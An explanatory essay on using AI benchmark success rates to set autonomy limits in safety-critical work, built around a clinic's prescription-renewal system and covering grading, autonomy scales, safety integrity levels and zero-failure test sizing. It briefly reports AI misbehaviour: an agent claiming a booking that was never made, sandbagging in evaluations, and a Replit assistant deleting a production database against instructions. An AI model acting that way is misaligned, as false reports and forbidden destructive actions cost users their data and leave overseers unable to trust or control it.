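# Using benchmark success rates to set autonomy limits for AI in safety-critical work

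## Test scores, autonomy levels and the step from one to the other

Organisations that give AI systems consequential work have to decide how much each system may do before a person checks it, and their evidence is usually a test score. Suppose an AI system for routine prescription renewals gets 99% of test cases right, and a clinic must decide whether the system may issue renewals without a doctor checking them. (Pilots in Utah already raise much the same question.) The 99% describes only how the system did on the test, so the clinic still has to work out what will happen to its patients and then decide how much risk to them it will accept.

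An autonomy limit is a rule stating which actions an AI system may take without prior human approval, and under what conditions. For example, a limit might be "Renew blood-pressure tablets for adults whose dose has not changed in a year; send every other request to a doctor."

### What a success rate measures

A task is one test case with defined inputs and a criterion for success. In the renewal test, a task would consist of a patient's record, a request, and the decision a competent prescriber should reach. A run is one attempt at a task. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, calls this a "trial" and recommends several per task because a model's output varies between attempts. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The success rate is the share of runs that succeed under that rule.

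A 99% success rate on its own could mean 500 different requests run once each or 100 requests run five times each, with five failures in either case. The second test covers a fifth as many requests, and all five failures might come from the same one.

These systems are mostly AI agents, a term with no settled meaning. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare OpenAI's definition, which stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently for the user, with Anthropic's, which stresses that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. For setting limits, it is enough to define an AI agent loosely as an AI system that takes actions in some environment, usually over several steps and through software tools. A program that sends an order to the pharmacy is an agent, while one that drafts a note for the doctor barely qualifies. An agent's score doesn't measure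 the model alone because, as Anthropic points out, the test also covers the software that feeds the model inputs and carries out its actions.

Safety-critical work is work in which a failure can cause death, injury or serious damage. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, surveyed proposals for agents in power grids, vehicles and robots, supercomputing and communication networks. They use the usual engineering definition of safety, freedom from unacceptable risk, and argue that high task performance is not the same as safety. An agent also has to stay inside hard limits when its goals conflict, when information is missing, or when conditions change without warning. A success rate may not measure any of this if the benchmark contains no such cases.

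Someone or something must also decide whether each run succeeded. An automatic check compares the result with an expected one, for instance by looking in the pharmacy database for the right drug at the right dose. These checks are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they reject valid answers that their designer did not foresee. Expert judgement, such as a pharmacist reading each decision, handles nuance better but costs far more. Many developers now use a second language model as the grader, working from written criteria, and Anthropic advises calibrating such graders against human ones. With any of these methods, the result can depend on whether the grader looks at what the agent reported or at what happened, because an agent can report that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

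Scoring errors are common enough to worry about. Anthropic gives the example of a model that found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the benchmark's designers had in mind, which the benchmark counted as a failure. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that two experts working independently should agree on whether a run passed. Many renewal requests would fail that test, since two physicians can easily disagree over sleeping pills for an 80-year-old. A few scoring errors matter more when the score is high. If a grader records five failures in 500 runs but wrongly passes three others, the true failure rate is 1.6% rather than 1%.

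### Grades of autonomy

"Autonomous" covers a range of arrangements. The OECD (2022) distinguishes four in its framework for classifying AI systems, using a typology that began in aviation. The first column below uses plainer names than the originals.

| Grade | OECD's term | What happens to a renewal request |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends only | No-action autonomy ("human support") | The system suggests a decision, and the doctor uses or ignores it |
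| Acts after approval | Low-action autonomy ("human-in-the-loop") | The system issues the renewal if the doctor agrees |
| Acts unless stopped | Medium-action autonomy ("human-on-the-loop") | The system issues the renewal unless the doctor vetoes it |
| Acts alone | High-action autonomy ("human-out-of-the-loop") | The system issues the renewal without involving a doctor |

Changing the names of the levels can help people agree on which level a system has. An autonomy limit has little effect if the people who write it and the people who work under it disagree about that. In an OECD survey, 151 people classified seven example systems. Their average consistency on the level of autonomy was 56% with three answers to choose from, among the lowest figures in the survey. They agreed well about AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, but poorly about a credit-scoring system. *Classifying AI Systems*,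 from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that people classified autonomy more accurately and consistently when the levels had descriptive labels than when they were called "high", "medium" and "low".

Under the third grade, "acts unless stopped", silence counts as consent, so when a doctor is too busy to look at the queue, the system is in effect operating at the fourth grade.

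*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans and directs the work while the agent helps on request. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any point. At level 3 the user is a consultant, whom the agent asks for expertise and preferences while it leads the work. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is blocked or before it takes a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch.

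The two scales grade different things, so their levels do not correspond. The OECD's scale most naturally grades a single action by whose agreement it needs, while Feng and colleagues grade the conduct of a whole job. Their level 4 agent might take two hundred actions alone and ask about one. The OECD's scale is more useful for writing an autonomy limit, since a clinic can let a system send reminders on its own but require approval for prescriptions.

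Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They take one agent with a fixed model, tools and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI) and describe how it would behave at each of the five autonomy levels. A very capable agent can be required to consult its user before every step, while a weak one can run unattended on a simple, well-scoped job. A benchmark score therefore doesn't determine an agent's autonomy level. Somebody has to choose the level, and they may cite the score as one of their reasons.

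They also sketch a procedure, called assisted evaluation, for turning test scores into autonomy levels. The agent first attempts the benchmark with no help. If its success rate reaches a threshold T, it counts as level 5. If not, a standby user begins to help, at first only by approving and rejecting, then more deeply with each round, until the agent reaches T. The level of help it needs to reach T determines its autonomy level. A third party could then issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which that agent may operate in a given environment.

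The idea is tidy, but it has a large gap because the sketch gives no method for choosing the threshold T. Nothing in it makes T depend on how much harm a failure would do, so a travel-booking agent and a prescribing agent could get the same level with the same score. Elsewhere in the essay, Feng and colleagues do consider the stakes, and they think level 1 suits high-stakes expert work and level 4 suits jobs with many low-stakes decisions. The evaluation procedure would need to make the same distinction.

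### From observed rate to permission

Going from "99% on the test" to "may issue renewals unreviewed" takes a chain of inference with five points on it:

1. The observed rate: the system succeeded in 99% of its runs.
2. The true rate on those tasks: the share it would get right over an unlimited number of runs.
3. The rate in actual use, on the requests that the clinic really receives.
4. The harm that results from the failures at that rate.
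5. Permission: a decision that this much harm is acceptable at this grade of autonomy.

Each step needs its own evidence, and a good result at one does nothing to support the next.

Chance separates the first two points, because the same system could score 98.4% or 99.6% if it took the same test again. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), further distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions from which those might have come. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the estimate also depends on which questions happened to be included, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.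 Evaluators often report one figure without stating which they mean. Only generalized accuracy is of much interest to the clinic, and even that falls short of point 3, because what patients send in may not resemble the benchmark questions.

The same system can have a lower success rate in a clinic than on a test because the mix of cases is different. In an invented example, a system fails on 0.5% of renewal requests from stable patients and on 10% of requests from patients whose kidney function has changed since the last prescription. If the second group makes up 5% of the test, the overall success rate is 99.0%. If it makes up 20% of the clinic's actual requests, the success rate there is 97.6%. Over 10,000 renewals, that is 240 mistakes instead of the roughly 100 expected from the test score, and 200 of the 240 affect patients with changed kidney function.

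The step to harm brings in severity. For a number of cases N, expected harm is

H = N × Σ (wᵢ × fᵢ × hᵢ)

where wᵢ is the share of cases of type i in actual use, fᵢ is the system's failure rate on that type, and hᵢ is the average harm of one such failure. (The shares wᵢ together make up the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of case occurs in actual use.) A benchmark's overall failure rate is a much thinner quantity. It replaces wᵢ with the shares that the test's designers happened to choose, and it sets every hᵢ to the same value. A system whose errors consist of refusing harmless renewals, which costs patients a phone call, can have exactly the same score as one whose errors consist of renewing drugs that have become dangerous.

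The last step is a decision that measuring the system cannot settle. Even a clinic that knew H exactly would have to decide whether to accept it, and whether to compare it with a perfect record or with the record of the tired doctors who now handle the queue.

### Thresholds that permit and thresholds that restrict

AI developers also use test thresholds in their safety frameworks, but there a high score on a dangerous capability leads to restrictions, whereas in the clinic's case a high score gives the system more freedom. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" level in any of these areas, and during development for one that reaches "Critical".

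OpenAI's Astra model is a recent example of how such a threshold works. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was then unreleased. On that basis, the company paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security controls. By 1 September it had run more evaluations, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the threshold. It found that, given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. Two days later the company released the model with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections.

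OpenAI restricted Astra because it could not rule out a high capability, in effect acting on the top of the plausible range. A clinic deciding whether to grant a system permission should act on the bottom of the range and assume the system is as unreliable as the results allow. OpenAI also worries about sandbagging, where a model performs differently in an evaluation than under real conditions, which makes the evaluation invalid. In tests for dangerous capabilities, the concern is a score that is too low, and one of the framework's remedies is to assume a conservative upper bound. The clinic's concern is a score that is too high, so it should test the system exactly as it will run, whereas a developer looking for dangerous capabilities has good reason to elicit the best performance it can.

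From here on, "threshold" without further qualification means the kind that permits.

### The same score at different grades

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. They distinguish augmentation, where a person reviews the output before it takes effect, from automation, where the output is the final action. They argue that coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because programmers reviewed the suggestions before they went into finished software. Without that review, each mistake would take effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the others may therefore be "a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system".

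If a reviewer catches a share c of the system's failures, the remaining 1 − c get through. A system with a 90% success rate makes 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 renewals. A doctor who catches nine in ten of them lets 100 through, as many as a 99% system would make with nobody checking. The degree of autonomy therefore affects how many failures lead to harm, so the required success rate, meaning the lowest rate at which a given degree of autonomy is acceptable, has to change with it. There is reason to be wary of optimistic guesses about c in practice, because Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of their approver level.

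The 90% example depends largely on the failures being unpredictable. Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models and found that reliability improved more slowly than accuracy, point out that an average success rate cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same identifiable tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. If all of the renewal system's errors involved one blood thinner, the clinic could send those requests to a doctor and let the system handle everything else. It could not do this if the errors were scattered. The average also gives a formatting slip the same weight as a deleted file. In one incident the researchers cite, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

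They consider the objection that this problem will take care of itself, since a system that never failed would be perfectly reliable by definition. They agree that this is true at 100% success, but note that current agents are far from that on realistic benchmarks. The objection also does little to help a clinic considering a system with a 99% success rate, because the decision depends on the 1% of cases where the system fails.

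In early 2026 NIST asked for comments on draft practices for benchmark testing, acknowledging in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on the same research as the reliability paper, recommends that anyone who publishes a claim based on a test result state whether it is about augmentation or automation, because 90% accuracy may be enough for augmentation but inadequate for automation.

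Rabanser and colleagues argue that the required reliability should rise with autonomy, but they give no figure for any level, a gap similar to the one in assisted evaluation. A clinic that accepts their recommendation in full still does not know whether 99% is enough to let its system act alone. Rabanser and colleagues also think that meeting a reliability threshold should be a necessary condition for deployment, and that organisations could justify releasing a system too early by treating it as a sufficient one.

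## How the required success rate is chosen

Whether 99% is enough for the clinic depends on the required success rate, and other fields were choosing such rates long before AI agents existed. Engineers of dangerous equipment set an absolute limit on how often it may fail. The British government compares self-driving vehicles with human drivers. A clinic could also weigh the harm from a failure against the effort of checking for one. These methods can produce very different required rates, even for the same system.

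### Absolute limits on failure

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts off the fuel when a boiler overheats. Its four safety integrity levels (SILs) limit how often a system may fail dangerously, and SIL 4 is the strictest.

Each level has two limits, because some safety functions sit idle until something goes wrong while others work all the time. For the idle kind, engineers estimate the average probability that the function fails when something calls on it. For the busy kind, they estimate dangerous failures per hour. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, puts the dividing line at one demand a year. PR electronics, another equipment maker, gives these bands:

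| Level | Low demand: chance of failure per demand | High or continuous demand: chance of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

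Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that engineers get the low-demand figure by dividing the rate of accidents they can tolerate by the rate at which demands arise. If a boiler overheats once in ten years and its owner will tolerate an explosion once in 20,000 years, the shut-off must fail on no more than one demand in 2,000, which puts it in SIL 3.

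The tolerable rate of explosions has to come from another source. Part 5 of the IEC standard *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) describes several methods, some of them qualitative, for determining the required safety integrity level from a risk. The right method depends on the industry and the circumstances.

Reading the wrong column can make a poor system look respectable. At 99%, the renewal system fails on one request in 100, which would just about pass for SIL 1 in the low-demand column. But the clinic's requests arrive all day. If there are 10,000 a year, the system's 100 failures come to about 0.011 per hour. If all of them were dangerous, that would be more than a thousand times the SIL 1 ceiling in the other column. To get under that ceiling, the system could make no more than one dangerous mistake in about 114,000 renewals.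 (The standard is for safety functions in equipment, so nobody would certify a prescribing agent this way. The sum only shows how much depends on the unit.)

Rabanser and colleagues cite a US Federal Aviation Administration target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would have one such error about every 33 years.

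An absolute limit doesn't loosen when the local doctors are careless or their time becomes expensive. But somebody has to say how many deaths are tolerable, and there is no established practice of doing so for AI agents. Al-Refai and colleagues treat graded certification for agents, of the kind that aviation and car-making already have, as something still to be built. Rates this low are also far below what a test of a few hundred cases can demonstrate, as the next section explains.

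### Comparison with people

Setting the required standard by comparison with people avoids naming a tolerable number of deaths. For example, section 2 of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the Secretary of State to write principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

That wording settles an argument about which human drivers to compare the vehicles with. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, had put forward three options: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and the average driver, with the vehicle required to be safer overall. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper on the draft principles, reports that everyone who responded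 to the Commissions wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they otherwise disagreed.

The average is a lower standard than it sounds, because it includes people who drive drunk, distracted or half asleep. A vehicle could match the average crash rate and still be worse than most sober, attentive drivers. For this reason, the department ranks "careful and competent" above the average, and its draft makes this higher standard the minimum. In workshops the department commissioned, members of the public were more willing to accept the standard once they understood it was higher than average.

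Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted a higher standard than "careful and competent". The department replies that nobody has defined one, and that a stricter British rule would go beyond a draft UN regulation, which also uses "careful and competent", and so delay the vehicles. If the vehicles are already safer than the drivers they would replace, a delay would lead to avoidable injuries. The department's main evidence that they are safer is research by Waymo, which operates driverless cars in the United States and found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. The department acknowledges that this research covers one operator in another country and compares its cars with average drivers.

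The department also considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early British deployments will be too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target. Risk also varies by type of road, some police forces' collision records have been unreliable, and collisions only show up after a vehicle has been authorised. The draft therefore has ten principles, most about behaviour that testers can check before authorisation, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition of a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

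The clinic would have much the same problems. It may never have measured how often its own doctors make mistakes on renewals. If a rushed doctor gets 97% right and a careful one gets 99.7%, a 99% system is more accurate than the rushed doctor but less accurate than the careful one. A system could also be more accurate than both overall but do worse for patients whose kidney function has changed. The British draft addresses the equivalent problem on the roads with a principle that no group of road users should bear a disproportionate increase in risk.

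### Weighing failures against the cost of review

The clinic could instead work backwards from what a check costs. Let p be the system's success rate, c the cost of having a doctor review one request, and H the cost of one failure that nobody reviews. (In the previous section, c was the share of failures that a reviewer catches and H was total expected harm.) Assume for now that review catches every error. Reviewing a request then costs c, and letting the system act alone costs (1 − p) × H on average. Acting alone is cheaper only if p is above

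p* = 1 − c/H

If a review costs $20 and an unreviewed failure costs $20,000, then c/H is 0.001 and p* is 99.9%. The clinic's 99% system falls well short. Each unreviewed renewal saves $20 of a doctor's time and adds $200 of expected harm, so over 10,000 renewals the clinic would save $200,000 and cause $2 million of harm. The same system could act alone if a failure cost less than $2,000. (Real reviewers miss some errors, which makes review less valuable and brings p* down.)

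This gives a way to choose the threshold T, which Feng and colleagues left open in their assisted evaluation, and T rises with the stakes. But the result is only as good as the estimate of H. If the clinic knows only that a failure costs between $2,000 and $200,000, p* could be anything from 99% to 99.99%. To estimate H, the clinic also has to put a price on an injury.

Relying on the formula alone would be a mistake, because p* also falls when review gets more expensive. If a review cost $200, p* would drop to 99%, although a wrong prescription would harm the patient just as much as before. Also, the clinic pays for the reviews but its patients bear most of the harm, so a clinic that counts only its own costs will set p* too low. An absolute limit avoids both problems, which is a good reason to set one first and use the break-even rate only where that rate is stricter.

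The formula also assumes that the alternative to acting alone is a competent review. For some patients the alternative is no examination at all.

### The first autonomous diagnostic AI

The AI system IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it to report more-than-mild disease without a clinician interpreting the images. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine.

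*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the manufacturer-funded trial behind the decision. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Expert graders at a reading centre used better images to decide who had the disease. The researchers had set goals in advance of 85% sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the system finds) and 82.5% specificity (the share of people without it whom the system clears).

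Among the 819 people whose results the researchers could fully analyse, the system detected the disease in 173 of the 198 who had it and correctly ruled it out in 556 of the 621 who did not. In the main statistical analysis, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%.

The 85% sensitivity goal was less strict than it looks, because to succeed the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. It did not show that true sensitivity was above 85%, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%. Abràmoff and colleagues explain that the goals of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity reflected both regulatory requirements and the number of people they expected to enrol.

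Missing about one case in eight falls far short of a break-even rate of 99.9%, but it compares well with the human record. In earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, certified ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. Fewer than half of people with diabetes were even getting eye examinations on the recommended schedule. The range from 33% to 73% shows how much a human benchmark can depend on the people and the study chosen for comparison.

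The FDA has since cleared several more systems for this task. It cleared the second, EyeArt, in 2020, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology. In April 2024, it cleared a third, AEYE-DS, for use with a handheld camera, according to Healio's *FDA clears fully autonomous AI for portable diabetic retinopathy screening* (2024). One of the newest is iPredict-DR, which the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) lists as a retinopathy detection device cleared on 2 July 2026.

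The goals have changed. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors work for the maker of AEYE-DS, reports goals of 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity for the system's first trial. The sensitivity goal is lower than IDx-DR's and the specificity goal is higher. AEYE-DS scored 93% and 91%, and the lower bounds of both confidence intervals cleared the goals, which was not true of IDx-DR's sensitivity. The two sets of goals may therefore not be strictly comparable, but they don't suggest a single correct number for this disease.

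### The EU AI Act's accuracy rule

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their life, but the Act sets no numerical threshold. The instructions for use must state the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. *Recital 74* adds that the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and on the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

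Comparing a system with the state of the art means comparing it with other machines, which is a weak test on its own because the best prescribing system on the market may still be too dangerous to use without supervision. A technical standard could eventually make the rule more specific, but AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, said in its guide to the accuracy and robustness rules that the relevant European standard, prEN 18229-2, was still in development.

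Article 15 does not yet apply to anyone. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. The Council of the EU (2026) gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the earlier date as 2 August 2026.
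- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The earlier date was 2 August 2027.

The accuracy rule may apply only in part to some of these products. The amended text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, lets the Commission limit several of the Act's requirements, including Article 15, where product law already protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems this covers. A European clinic can eventually expect its supplier to declare an accuracy figure, but the clinic will have to judge for itself whether that figure justifies allowing renewals without review.

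### When failures differ in severity

An obvious objection to any single required success rate is that it counts a typing error and a fatal dose as equal failures. Two renewal systems might both succeed 99% of the time. All of system A's failures are typing errors, which cost $50 each to fix. System B's failures are the same except that one in every hundred is a fatal dose, which the clinic values at $5 million. On average, failures cost 50 cents per renewal with A and about $500 with B. If a review costs $20, only A should act without one.

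The break-even formula can account for this if H is the average cost of a failure, which is $50 for A and about $50,000 for B. That makes p* 60% for A and 99.96% for B. But the clinic has to know these averages. B gives a fatal dose once in 10,000 renewals, so a test of 500 cases would most likely show only a few typing errors for either system. The objection is therefore right about a single success rate, and pricing the failures seen in testing more accurately doesn't fully answer it.

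One reply is to set a separate limit for each kind of failure. The IDx-DR trial did this in a simple way. Someone whose case is missed can lose their sight, while a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment with an eye specialist, so Abràmoff and colleagues call sensitivity a patient safety criterion. They also reported that the system found 37 of the 38 people whose disease already threatened their sight. Most of the cases it missed were milder, so the overall sensitivity of 87% made the system look more dangerous than it was. The engineering limits also separate failures by severity. IEC 61508 counts only dangerous failures, and the aviation target counts only catastrophic ones. The clinic might accept one clerical slip in 100 renewals but only one dangerous dose in 100,000.

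Another option is to weight each failure and calculate a single score, but the weights chosen can bring the original problem back. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's safety by how often it breaks preset rules, such as a ban on destructive operations, and by how severe the violations are. Low-severity violations have a weight of 0.25, medium 0.5 and high 1. The score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average weight of the violations. A high-severity violation therefore counts only four times as much as a low-severity one, even if the first is a fatal dose and the second a typing error. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of its tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of them.

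Rabanser and colleagues don't let good results elsewhere make up for a poor safety score. They leave safety out of their overall reliability figure, because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. They treat any worsening in safety as a breach of a "hard constraint".

For the clinic, a hard constraint could mean that a single dangerous dose during testing rules out unreviewed renewals, even if every other answer was right. This rule is sensible, but system B would usually pass it because a fatal dose would probably not appear in 500 cases. A stricter constraint would prevent the software from renewing a blood thinner without a doctor's approval, so the clinic would no longer have to estimate how often the system would get those renewals wrong without review.

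## How many trials it takes to show a success rate

At $20 a review and $20,000 a failure, the clinic's break-even success rate was 99.9%. Suppose the supplier produces a new version of the renewal system, and the clinic tries it on 300 requests and finds no mistakes. This doesn't show that the new version meets the break-even rate, because a system well below that rate could produce the same result. A system with a 99% success rate would get through 300 requests without a mistake about 5% of the time, and one with a 99.5% success rate would do so 22% of the time.

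### Tests with no failures

Let f be the true failure rate. If every run has the same chance f of failing, and no run affects another, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of f that makes this chance exactly 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, so the clinic has good evidence for a success rate of 99% but not for 99.9%.

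Solving for n gives the number of clean runs that a required success rate calls for, n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f). Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, use this formula to size tests for software that estimates shoppers' ages at self-checkouts. They arrive at about 60 under-age faces to show 95% reliability, 600 for 99.5% and 1,500 for 99.8%. For the rates that interest the clinic, the numbers at 95% confidence are:

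| Required success rate | Runs needed if none fail | Runs needed if one fails | Runs needed if two fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |
| 99.99% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | about 63,000 |

Each further nine in the success rate multiplies the work by ten.

Here, 95% confidence means that if the clinic ran the same test on many systems that were all exactly at the limit, about 5% of them would pass. It doesn't mean that the system has a 95% chance of meeting the target. The choice of 95% is a convention. Kalra and Paddock (2016) note in *Driving to Safety*, a report on self-driving cars from the research organisation RAND, that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components. Showing a 99% success rate would take 69 clean runs at 50% confidence and 459 at 99% confidence.

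### When some runs fail

A failure doesn't have to end the test, but it raises the price. With k failures in n runs, the upper bound is the value of f at which k failures or fewer would have a 5% chance:

Σ C(n, i) × fⁱ × (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs fail. When k is 0, this is the same as the earlier formula. When k is 1 and f is 1%, n comes to 473, so a single mistake costs the clinic another 174 runs.

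The clinic has to fix the size of the test in advance. If it plans 299 runs but extends the test to 473 whenever it sees one failure, a system with a true success rate of exactly 99% has two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

Statisticians call the range this method produces the Clopper-Pearson interval. It is also called the exact interval because it uses the binomial probabilities directly. The common shortcut approximates those probabilities with a bell curve, which is unreliable when failures are rare. After 300 runs without a failure, the shortcut gives a failure rate of exactly zero, with no margin of error.

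The old version of the renewal system failed five times in 500 runs, which gives a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.3% to 2.3% for its failure rate. That interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Since the clinic only needs to know how bad the system might be, it can put the whole 5% at the upper end, which gives an upper bound of 2.1% on the failure rate. The observed 99% success rate is therefore compatible with 210 mistakes in 10,000 renewals. To show a true success rate of at least 99% with five failures, the clinic would need 1,049 runs, for an observed success rate of about 99.5%.

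### Why good systems fail the test

A system that only just meets the 99% target will nearly always fail the test, because it has a 5% chance of completing 299 runs without a mistake. A system with a true success rate of 99.5% fails half as often as the clinic allows, but has only a 22% chance of passing. At 99.9%, the chance is 74%. To have an 80% chance of passing, a system would need a failure rate of about one-thirteenth of the limit.

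The chance that a test passes a system that deserves to pass is called its power. Raising it takes a larger test that tolerates some failures. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a report on testing AI for vehicles and trains, gives a formula for the size:

n ≥ [a√(f(1 − f)) + b√(f₀(1 − f₀))]² / (f₀ − f)²

Here f₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate and f is the rate the tester expects, which Wiesbrock takes to be half of f₀. The numbers a and b come from the normal distribution and depend on how often the tester is willing to fail a good system and pass a bad one. For 80% power and 95% confidence, they are 0.84 and 1.645. If f₀ is 1% and f is 0.5%, the test needs about 2,000 trials, and the system may fail up to 12 of them. For a 99.9% success target, the test needs about 20,000 trials.

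If a clinic can run only the 299-run test, a system below the required success rate still has at most a 5% chance of passing. But the test will also reject most systems that are moderately better than required, and a supplier who believes in the product will want to try again.

### Where testing gives out

A few thousand runs are possible, though they may be expensive. The engineering limits in the previous section can require far more. A continuously operating SIL 4 safety function must average less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes 300 million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 34,000 years on one machine. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for SIL 4 software, while another acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability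 that way.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the software would run for about ten billion hours between failures on average. Testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

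Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. In Butler and Finelli's experimental data, one program's failure rate fell from 98% per input after one fix to less than 0.1% after six. Extending the trend, they calculated that the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and that finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years. Early fixes remove the bugs that cause the most failures, so each remaining bug takes longer to appear.

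Butler and Finelli did find an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in normal use, which matters for office work like the clinic's. Their flight software receives ten inputs a second, and a test can't go much faster than that. A system that receives one input a month could show the same reliability in 16 days if testers can feed it ten a second. The renewal system is closer to the second kind, because a computer can replay a year of old requests in far less than a year. But Butler and Finelli also point out that somebody has to check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

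Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer who starts with no opinion about a program should believe after watching it run for t₀ hours without a failure. Under their model, the chance that it will run another t hours without a failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a one-in-ten chance of lasting another 9,000. The observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure before it had an even chance of lasting another billion.

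The observer could start with a favourable opinion instead, but nearly all the confidence would then have to come from that opinion rather than from the test. To claim a million hours after a test of 1,000, the observer must in effect have believed in the million from the start. Littlewood and Strigini looked for evidence that could justify such a belief, including the developer's record. If ten out of ten earlier projects met their target, the chance that the next one will is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%, far below the confidence that an aircraft requires.

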